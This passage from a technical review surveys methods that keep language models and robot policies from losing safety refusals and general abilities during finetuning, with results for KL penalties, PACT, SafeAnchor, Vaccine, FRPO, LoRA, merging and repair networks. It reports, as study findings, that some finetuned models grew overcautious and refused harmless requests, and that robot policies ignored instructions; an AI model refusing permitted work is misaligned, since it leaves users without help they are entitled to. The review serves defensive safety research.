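$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

$\theta_{0,i}$ is the starting value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight $i$, which the developer calculates in advance from old data. The penalty protects safety if those data are safety examples, and general ability if they are general text.

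This method has helped only a little on language models. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, it raised the safety score by 8.5 points compared with ordinary finetuning, but lowered the score on the new tasks by 3.3 points. In *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, it reduced harmful compliance from 14% to 9.5% after benign medical finetuning, and from 81% to 78.5% after benign finance finetuning.

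A likely weakness of the penalty is that it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it treats each weight as if it acted alone. Suppose that safety depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, and finetuning moves them all by the same small amount in the same direction. With the full matrix, the estimated damage would grow with the square of the summed change. The penalty instead adds up the squares of the 1,000 separate changes, which underestimates the damage by a factor of 1,000. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate would also restrict harmless changes that the new task needs.

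### Penalties on changes to the outputs

A KL penalty lets the weights move freely as long as the model's predictions stay close to the starting model's. A common form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of texts on which the two models should agree. The choice of $S$ largely determines what the penalty protects. Harmful requests protect refusals directly, whereas text from the new task protects other abilities only if the effect carries over.

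Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, relied on such a carry-over. SelfAug penalises KL(new‖starting) on the prompt tokens, which the supervised loss leaves out, while the model learns from the answers as usual. It needs no extra data. The researchers finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents. The test of this skill gives one point for a correct answer, none for a missing one and minus one for a wrong one, averaged and expressed as a percentage:

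| Training | Document questions | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −13.1 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| LoRA with replay of self-written examples | 6.2 | 58.0 | 68.4 |
| LoRA with self-distillation | 4.3 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| LoRA with SelfAug's penalty | 10.9 | 62.1 | 69.5 |

The penalty restored more than half of the lost instruction following and nearly all of the lost maths, and the model did slightly better on the new task. The replay method in the table generates user requests from the model, much as Ding and Wang did. In this trial it lowered the score on the new task by 2.5 points. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other training data, SelfAug raised instruction following from 63.8% to 68.0%, again below the starting model's score.

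Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that when the finetuning data included harmful examples, a weak penalty on every token failed to preserve refusals and a strong one stopped the model from learning its task. They therefore tried to constrain only the tokens that matter for safety.

### Anchoring the tokens of a refusal

Qi and colleagues had already proposed protecting the first few tokens of each answer, since those determine whether a model refuses. Their loss gives a token position less weight as the finetuned model's predictions there approach a set distance from the starting model's.

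Wang and colleagues designed PACT, which selects words instead of positions. They compared the chat and base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability increased most, on average, in the chat version. The list includes "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, and banning them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens made little difference. However, a model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" might refuse almost anything, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

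During finetuning, PACT applies a KL penalty to these 50 tokens only. The main trials mixed 10% harmful examples into the data for an ordinary task. When the model was Qwen and the task was school maths, PACT reduced harmful compliance on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 94.5% to 29.5%, while maths accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.9%. Qi and colleagues' method left harmful compliance at 80% and maths accuracy at 56%.

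Focusing on a few tokens explains only part of this success. In a test on news classification, again with 10% harmful data, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left harmful compliance at 73%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69%, and giving the most important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference predictions that the penalty keeps the model close to. Even the starting model is less likely to refuse once a harmful answer has begun, so PACT blends in the predictions this model makes without seeing the user's request. Benign data contain no harmful answers, so this change should matter much less when finetuning on them.

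When Wang and colleagues removed the harmful examples, ordinary finetuning on news classification raised harmful compliance only from 7% to 8%, so PACT had little harm to prevent. PACT brought compliance to 6% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

PACT's penalty also pushes the model away from its starting behaviour, because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the safety weights but leaves the finetuned model's probabilities unweighted. If the starting model gives two safety tokens equal probability and their weights are 3 and 1, the penalty pulls the model towards a split of 75% to 25%, even before finetuning has changed anything. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B ended up safer than it began, with HarmBench compliance falling from 9.5% to zero despite harmful training data. The trials did not measure needless refusals, which are the obvious risk of such a push.

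### Anchoring safety directions

SafeAnchor protects directions in the space of LoRA weights. It runs 500 safety examples through the model and calculates the Fisher matrix for each layer, this time including the interactions that elastic weight consolidation leaves out. On average, about eight directions in a layer accounted for 90% of the sensitivity. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Before each update, SafeAnchor removes the part of the task gradient that points along the sensitive directions. Layers with little bearing on safety keep some of it.
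2. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on safety examples close to those from before the current round.
3. After each round, the developer tests refusals. If they have fallen by more than 5%, the model trains briefly on a mixture of safety and task examples.
4. The developer recalculates the sensitive directions and adds them to the old ones.

Most of the safety improvement came from the projection in step 1. Its strict form raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the score on the new tasks by 4.4 points. The relaxed form raised the safety score to 82.4 and lowered the new-task score by only 1.9 points. The KL penalty added another 1.3 points to the safety score, and the monitoring added 1.5. These results are evidence against Springer and colleagues' claim that defences of this kind must fail. But omitting step 4 lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1, so the sensitive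 directions do seem to move, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggested.

After two further rounds of finetuning, on finance and science, the safety score was 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 with ordinary finetuning, so safety still eroded with SafeAnchor, but far more slowly. The main results don't include a test of needless refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models became both safer and more overcautious, so a high refusal rate alone isn't enough to show whether SafeAnchor preserved the original behaviour.

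### Vaccine on benign data

Some defences act before finetuning begins. *Vaccine* (2024) was an early attempt to protect models whose users might upload harmful data. As the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it changes the original safety training to

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

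where $\epsilon$ is a small disturbance to the model's internal vectors. Each step finds the disturbance that most increases the safety loss, then adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe in spite of it. The hope is that later finetuning will disturb the vectors in similar ways and do less harm.

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* found that the Vaccine defence made models comply with more harmful requests after finetuning on benign data. After medical finetuning, the model with Vaccine complied with 99% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for the model with no defence. After finance finetuning, the rates were 94% and 81%. Two other defences designed with harmful data in mind each raised compliance in one of the two fields, SAP to 21.5% in medicine and RepNoise to 88.5% in finance. The paper attributes Vaccine's result to the way it disturbs the vectors along the gradient of the task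 loss, which pushes them towards harmful behaviour when there are no harmful examples.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that Vaccine raised their safety score by 15.3 points, also on ordinary data. They applied it once, before any finetuning, as its designers intended. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* refers to the gradient of the new task in its explanation, which suggests that it applied Vaccine during the benign finetuning. If so, the two trials tested different procedures, and the 99% figure came from using the method at the wrong stage. In either case, a defence that works against harmful data may not be safe to use on harmless data.

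*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* also searches for a worst disturbance, but defines it as the one that moves the outputs furthest, measured by KL divergence, from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. It then trains the model to resist that disturbance. This gives the search a meaningful direction even when the data contain nothing harmful. A second penalty limits how much activations change in the layers that drift most. Harmful compliance was 2.5% after finetuning on code, 2.0% after finance and 4.0% after medicine, all below the starting model's 4.5%. The model also solved 78% of programming problems, compared with 72% after ordinary finetuning.

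### Self-distillation

Another approach, self-distillation finetuning, has the starting model rewrite each supplied answer in its own words. The developer checks that the rewritten answer is still correct, then trains on it. The model should then learn the same content with less change to its style.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, self-distillation preserved maths almost completely but restored only 5.9 of the 23.1 points lost in instruction following. It also lost about a fifth of the gain on document questions. With the other training data, its score on those questions was −17.0, below both the starting model (−13.1) and ordinary LoRA (−7.2). Huang and colleagues add that rewriting works poorly when a task requires a strict output format. They developed a rival method, but their results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model can still forget when it trains on a fixed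 set of its own answers instead of generating new ones as it learns.

### Using the finetuned model's answer as context

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* leaves the finetuned model unchanged and combines it with the starting model at inference time. The finetuned model first answers the user's request. The starting model then writes the final reply, given the request, that answer and a fixed instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The method requires no additional training or access to the weights.

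The researchers tested 16 public models finetuned for maths or programming, and three that they had finetuned themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. These are some of the averages:

| Test | Starting model | Finetuned model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Following instructions, maths models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
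| Programming | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Answering questions in conversation, programming models | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| Error in nutrition estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Recognising that a request isn't about food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

The combination kept most of the new skill and came within 2.2 points of the starting models' general scores on average. It also handled requests that needed both the new skill and general abilities, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal described in another language and replying in that language.

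The average loss of 33.2 points under ordinary finetuning is the unweighted mean of 11 general measures. The last two rows of the table contribute losses of 75.4 and 76.2 points, although they come from only three models. Without them, the mean loss is 23.7 points. Both rows also describe a model that gives an English nutrition estimate whatever the user asks, which is more likely a new habit than lost knowledge of other languages.

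The researchers ran two controls on the nutrition task to test whether a second attempt at the answer would help by itself. When the starting model received its own first answer as context, its error stayed high at 36.6. When the finetuned model received its own first answer, it recognised only 17.9% of requests that weren't about food. The gain therefore depends on combining the two models. The finetuned model can also be combined with a model other than the one it started from. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model, had an error of 17.4 alone and 14.1 when it received the answers of a finetuned model with 4 billion weights, whose own error was 16.5.

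This method needs two models to answer every request, one after the other, which makes the product slower and more expensive to run. The study did not test harmful requests. If finetuning has weakened refusals, the starting model would receive a harmful draft with an instruction to treat it as helpful. It might still refuse, but Qi and colleagues' experiments with the openings of harmful answers give reason to check that it does before relying on this method for safety.

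## Trials of remedies that limit, average or repair the weights

Developers can also protect old behaviour by controlling the weights directly. The maker of the starting model can train it to withstand later changes, whoever finetunes it can restrict how the weights move, and anyone who has the weights from before and after finetuning can try to repair the result.

### Training the starting model to withstand finetuning

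Most remedies work only if the person who finetunes the model chooses to use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed the reinforcement learning that gives a model its safety behaviour in the first place. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a model that would still earn a high reward after any moderate change to its outputs:

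$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\right]\le\rho$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward, and $Q$ is any model that later finetuning might produce. The minimum picks out the worst such $Q$, and training raises the reward in that worst case. $\rho$ limits the average change over prompts, so $Q$ may change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on others.

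Nobody could try every $Q$, but the worst case has a simple formula. For each prompt, FRPO replaces the average reward with

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ guards against larger changes. Suppose one model earns a reward of 1 for 80% of its answers and 0 for the rest, while another always earns 0.8. Their average rewards are equal, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the first scores only 0.32 and the second still scores 0.8. FRPO therefore favours models that are consistently safe over models that occasionally fail badly.

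The change to GRPO is small. In this study, GRPO gives answer $i$ a weight of $A_i$, its reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Apart from a correction for small groups, FRPO gives it

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\text{group average of } e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right)$$

which approaches $A_i$ when $\lambda$ is very large. If one answer in four fails and the others succeed, GRPO gives the failure a weight of −0.75, and FRPO at $\lambda = 0.2$ gives it −0.58. If one answer succeeds and three fail, GRPO gives the success 0.75, but FRPO gives it only 0.20. FRPO thus puts relatively more effort into removing rare failures.

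Sabbaghi and colleagues gave copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using GRPO for some copies and FRPO for others. The copies were about equally safe after this training. The researchers then finetuned them on Alpaca or school maths without special precautions. In both cases, the FRPO copies refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench than the GRPO copies did. After maths training, FRPO's advantage was larger for Mistral than for Qwen, but Mistral's safety also fell more sharply, so FRPO slowed the loss but did not stop it.

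This protection did not reduce learning of the new task. After finetuning on school maths, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% and the GRPO version 55.5%, and their MMLU scores were almost identical. But when the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the models that kept more of their safety became slightly less helpful.

FRPO can protect general abilities too. The researchers trained copies of a maths model with GRPO or FRPO until each copy solved 73% of a set of competition problems, then finetuned them with LoRA on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO copy's maths score fell to 42.3%, and the best FRPO copy's fell to 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on programming.

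The theory behind FRPO covers smaller changes than these. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for safety training from the KL divergence they measured in trial finetuning runs, which was mostly between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. But the limit $\rho$ in the objective applies to whole answers. A 100-token answer that diverges by 0.1 per token diverges by about 10 in total, so ordinary finetuning can easily exceed the limit that the theory covers. The case for FRPO therefore depends on the experiments. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings for Mistral, FRPO preserved more of the safety reward than GRPO.

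### Limiting the update with LoRA

A developer who finetunes someone else's model can limit the change with LoRA, which keeps the update to each weight matrix low-rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning by training Llama 2 7B on code or maths. They used LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

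When trained on programming instructions, LoRA at the usual low ranks learned less than full finetuning. After four passes through the data, it solved 35.8% of HumanEval problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, whereas full finetuning reached 49.7% at its best. But full finetuning lowered the average on the old tests to 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. At rank 256, LoRA matched full finetuning on programming and still forgot less.

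LoRA had less of an advantage in maths. At rank 256 it forgot nearly as much as full finetuning, scoring 56.7% on the old tests after 16 passes, against 55.9% for full finetuning. Full finetuning also reached its best maths score in fewer passes, which gave it the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When the researchers trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code instead of instructions, LoRA learned less than full finetuning even at rank 256. It scored 22.4% on HumanEval, against 26.3% for full finetuning, but about seven points higher on the old tests.

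LoRA could forget less partly because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new data equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more than full finetuning, which matters because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss of earlier ability under plain LoRA. Adding a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation preserved about four percentage points of that ability, but strong penalties slowed or reduced learning.

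Biderman and colleagues did not test safety, and their base model had no trained refusals to lose. LoRA protected refusals well in experiments by Kim and colleagues, but not in the small Qwen model that Springer and colleagues tested.

Studies disagree on whether higher ranks do more damage to safety. Gulati and Raval saw more misalignment at higher ranks when they trained on racist answers, and *SPQR* (2025) found that higher ranks did more damage to the safety of models that generate images. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found the opposite when training Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, training caused broad misalignment at rank 1, but the misalignment rate fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, the rank-1 version learned nothing. Two of these three studies used harmful data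 and the third did not test language models, so they don't show which rank is safest for benign finetuning of language models.

LoRA may also help with the safety training itself. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) conjectures that full finetuning on refusals harms reasoning because it changes the weights in many unnecessary directions, and proposes LoRA to avoid this.

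SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, edits a LoRA correction after training. It takes the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base version as a guide to where safety training acted. If a layer's correction points too far away from that difference, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection onto the difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this on the models they had finetuned. These are results for the larger models, taking the most accurate version under each method:

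| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, LoRA | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science reasoning | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, school maths | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B, science reasoning | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA helped on maths, but on science reasoning it made both models less accurate and more harmful. After maths training, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama gave harmful replies only 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the starting model's 45.9%. The results may be uneven because chat training changes much more than safety, so the difference between the base and chat models is a crude guide to safety.

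### Merging two sets of weights

The simplest repair is to average the weights from before and after finetuning:

$$W^* = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{after}}$$

If a weight was 0.50 before finetuning and is 0.70 afterwards, $\alpha = 0.25$ sets it to 0.55. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the starting model, and setting it to 1 keeps the finetuned one.

Merging the starting and finetuned weights can remove a larger share of the damage to old tasks than of the gain on the new one. If the loss on old tasks grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights, as in the curvature estimate, and the loss on the new task grows with the square of the distance from the finetuned weights, then a model halfway between them has a quarter of the damage and three-quarters of the gain. Real losses don't always have this shape. The Gemma model that Lin and colleagues averaged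 in this way lost more than half of its score on medical calculations.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) traces the method to WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 to keep image models robust after finetuning. Robotics researchers have also merged policies this way.

Merging can also combine two models descended from the same base, rather than a starting model and its finetuned version. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with GatorTronLlama, which they had made by continuing the base model's pretraining on hospital notes and medical literature. Besides ordinary averaging, they tried SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, to avoid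 shrinking the weights overall.

GatorTronLlama scored 69.0% on medical knowledge but only 22.4% on following instructions, while the chat model scored 68.5% and 52.5%. A SLERP merge 70% of the way towards the chat model followed instructions almost as well as the chat model (51.7%) and scored slightly higher than either parent on medical knowledge (69.7%). Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with over 18 hours to finetune GatorTronLlama on medical instructions on the same processor.

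This trial provides little evidence about how well merging preserves a new skill, because GatorTronLlama started only half a point ahead in medical knowledge. It also isn't strictly a test of forgetting, since GatorTronLlama was built from the base model and had never received Meta's instruction training.

Lyu and colleagues then finetuned the models on five kinds of clinical writing, such as summarising radiology reports. A SLERP merge did best on all five, but an ordinary average did worse on every task than the version of GatorTronLlama trained on medical instructions. The study didn't test refusals or clinical safety, and the researchers say clinicians still need to check the models' output for accuracy.

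### Keeping only the strongest parts of an update

Merging shrinks every part of an update equally. Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, keeps some parts at full strength and deletes the rest. For each weight matrix, it splits the change $D$ into simple patterns:

$$D = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, or pattern, and $s_i$ is its strength. Abro and Tahir argue that the changes a task needs are concentrated in a few strong patterns, while random noise from training on small batches spreads over many weak ones. For a square matrix, DG-Hard deletes every pattern weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength, a threshold that Gavish and Donoho derived in 2014 for separating signal from noise. The repair needs both sets of weights but no data or training, and takes minutes on one graphics processor.

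They tested it on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They fully finetuned each model on seven tasks separately, then ran nine unrelated benchmarks on each of the 14 results. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points and 55 had risen by at least three. The table compares DG-Hard with merging, and with using LoRA at rank 16 in place of full finetuning:

| Method | Damage undone or avoided | Unplanned improvements kept | Accuracy on the new task kept |
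|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Merging | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| LoRA | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

In the worst case, medical finetuning cut Qwen's score on school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard undid 87.6% of that fall, which implies a score of about 82%, and merging undid 92.3%. DG-Hard's main advantage was keeping more of the unplanned improvements. It gave the better balance for nearly all the Qwen models, but for Llama, merging was better on four tasks and DG-Hard on one.

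The last column measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps, so a high figure does not mean that the model kept most of its gain from finetuning. If finetuning raised a model's accuracy from 80% to 84% and the repair lowered it to 81.7%, the model would keep 97.3% of its accuracy but less than half of its gain.

The results don't establish that DG-Hard works by removing noise. The curvature estimate implies that random changes to the weights do little harm unless they are very large, so removing them should restore little. Merging undid almost as much damage without using the patterns, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the update smaller. Palit and colleagues recovered old facts with the opposite edit, removing the largest pattern in each matrix. Where the damage lies probably depends on what the model has forgotten and how long it has trained.

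Abro and Tahir also measured safety in six of the finetuned models. These are the shares of harmful HarmBench requests that each model refused:

| Model and new task | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, finding answers in text | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
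| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, finding answers in text | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |

Without using any safety data, DG-Hard undid more than half of the safety loss in each of the four models that had become less safe. It also reduced excessive caution in Qwen, whose refusals of harmless requests had risen from 2.8% to 15.6% after it was trained to find answers in text. DG-Hard brought the rate down to 4.0%. The recovery was less complete on a test that scores how harmful the answers are. Training on pronoun puzzles had raised the Llama model's score from 0.048 to 0.140, and DG-Hard lowered it only about halfway, to 0.093.

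In the last row, the repaired Qwen model refused fewer harmful requests than either the starting model or the finetuned one. The difference from the starting model is 3.5 points and may be due to chance, since the starting model's own score varied by two points across the table. Because DG-Hard uses the starting weights, its success can't show whether the lost behaviour remained in the finetuned model.

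### Adding a separate repair network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the finetuned weights alone and attached a small second network. It reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction just before the model chooses its next token:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

Here $h$ is the finetuned model's final activation, $h_{\text{side}}$ is the correction, and $\lambda(x)$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. The gate should open for general questions and close for the finetuning task, so that the correction doesn't affect the new skill.

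Training a repair network for every finetuned model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers trained repair networks for several finetuned versions of the same model, then trained another network, a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of new repair networks. To repair a new model, they run 150 general prompts through it, record how its activations differ from the starting model's, and give that record to the hypernetwork. This takes less than a minute and adds about 0.13% to the number of weights.

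They tested this on the base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had finetuned with LoRA on 12 tasks. In the main test, the hypernetwork learned from nine tasks and repaired models trained on the other three. Averages over 15 general benchmarks were:

| Model | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

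In Tang and colleagues' headline result, HyperRepair brought the finetuned models back to 93.4% of the starting models' general score. They were at about 82% before repair, so HyperRepair closed a little over 60% of the gap. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of their average score on the new tasks.

Some of that improvement is new learning, because the repair networks and the hypernetwork were trained largely on the training sets of the same 15 benchmarks. One Qwen model lost almost nothing in finetuning, averaging 63.1 afterwards, but the repair raised its score to 66.7, well above the starting model. A fairer test would measure abilities that the repair networks were not trained on. In Llama, abilities that require longer answers recovered less fully. All three finetuned versions scored zero on competition maths, and the repair raised their scores to between 8% and 11%, compared with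 19.9% before finetuning.

Much of the repair also didn't depend on tailoring the network to each model. When the researchers gave every Qwen model the same repair network, the general score was only 2.2 points lower than when they generated one for each model. They did not measure safety, and their base models had no safety training to recover.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method with a similar design, deals only with safety. A hypernetwork generates a side network that uses a finetuned chat model's activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The system refuses harmful prompts, and the finetuned model answers the rest as usual. On models finetuned for tasks that were not used to train the hypernetwork, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the new tasks stayed within 1% of the finetuned models' on average.

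HyperSafe works as a filter, so it blocks harmful requests without restoring the model's own tendency to refuse them. It might also block harmless requests that look suspicious, and a test of accuracy on the new task would not detect this. If a developer releases the finetuned weights, anyone can run them without the side network.

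## Robot experiments: what a vision-language model loses when it learns to act

Robot policies show what happens to a model's old abilities when it learns to output movements instead of sentences, a task very unlike anything it did before.

To build RT-2, an early robot policy from Google DeepMind, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided each part of a movement into 256 steps and trained the model to write every action as a short string of numbers. One version of the model had no convenient tokens for these numbers, so they overwrote the 256 tokens it used least. The robot data were also narrow. The starting models had learned from about a billion captioned images, drawn from a collection in 109 languages, while the demonstrations came from 13 robots in an office kitchen and covered a few skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers.

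Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found that before any robot training, Gemma 3 12B gave far lower probability to actions written in rarely used tokens than to actions written in words. Lin and colleagues' analysis of learning rates implies that training on data with many unlikely tokens requires smaller steps, so action tokens should cause a lot of forgetting.

### Question answering before and after

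Hancock and colleagues gave 12 tests of image understanding to the robot policy OpenVLA and to Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. They also tested ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it moves. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| MMStar (general, multiple choice) | 38.8 | 0 | 0 |
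| MMBench, English | 66.2 | 0 | 3.7 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 55.7 | 43.0 | 4.1 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 30.8 | 0 | 25.6 |

OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the 12 tests, but this exaggerates how much it had forgotten. MMStar questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. A model that scores zero is not giving answers that the marking program can parse, perhaps because it writes action tokens whatever the question. OpenVLA's 43.0% on the Chinese version of MMBench, if it isn't an error, also means that some of the knowledge needed for the English version survived. ECoT did little better overall, so training to write about robot tasks did not preserve the ability to answer other questions.

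*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse in two policies from the company Physical Intelligence. PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind both, correctly answered 53.8% of questions on VQAv2, a standard test about photographs, compared with 9.9% for π0-FAST and 8.2% for π0.5. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 sometimes repeated a single word and sometimes produced a fragment such as "Kitchen pan". The fragments often named things that were in the picture, so π0.5 could evidently still recognise some objects but had lost the ability to write a sentence about them.

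### Ignoring the instruction

A policy can also stop following the user's instructions. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) told a robot running π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, to put a spoon in a bin. The robot picked up a piece of rubbish instead, which is a sensible thing to do when clearing a table.

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to the structure of robot data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of camera images, each paired with a different action, but only one instruction. They argue that this imbalance teaches a model to choose its actions from the images alone.

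A short calculation shows when that would happen. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Without reading the instruction, the lowest average loss a policy can reach is the entropy $H(a \mid v)$, which measures how uncertain the action is once the image is known. With the instruction, the lowest loss is $H(a \mid v, \ell)$. The most that reading can save is therefore

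$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

where $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. If every picture with an open drawer comes with the instruction to close it, this is zero, and training gives the model no reason to read. Even in a dataset with several possible tasks per scene, most images show a movement already under way. A gripper halfway to the spoon gives the task away, so the instruction matters mainly in the first few images.

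This means that neglect of instructions isn't necessarily forgetting. A policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations would have the same incentive to ignore language. Xu and colleagues think that the imbalance also makes forgetting worse, and they propose to split the policy in two:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\, L(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The first part, $\pi^p$, learns from images alone which movements are possible. The second part, $L$, then learns to judge which of those movements fits the instruction. The paper reports that the resulting policy handles unfamiliar instructions, objects and surroundings better than existing policies. Some of the improvement may come from a ready-made grasping model used for the first part.

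### Co-training on web data

The oldest remedy is a form of replay. RT-2's developers mixed the original web data into the robot training, so that robot data made up about half of the mixture for one model and two-thirds for another. They then compared ways of training on objects, backgrounds and rooms that the robot had not seen:

| Training | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
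| Robot data, no pretraining | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 44% | 63% |

Brohan and colleagues attribute the gain from web data to less forgetting. Mixing in web data helped the larger model or made no difference in each of the six test conditions. The smaller model's average combines large changes in both directions. Its success rate with easy unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but its success rate against difficult backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%.

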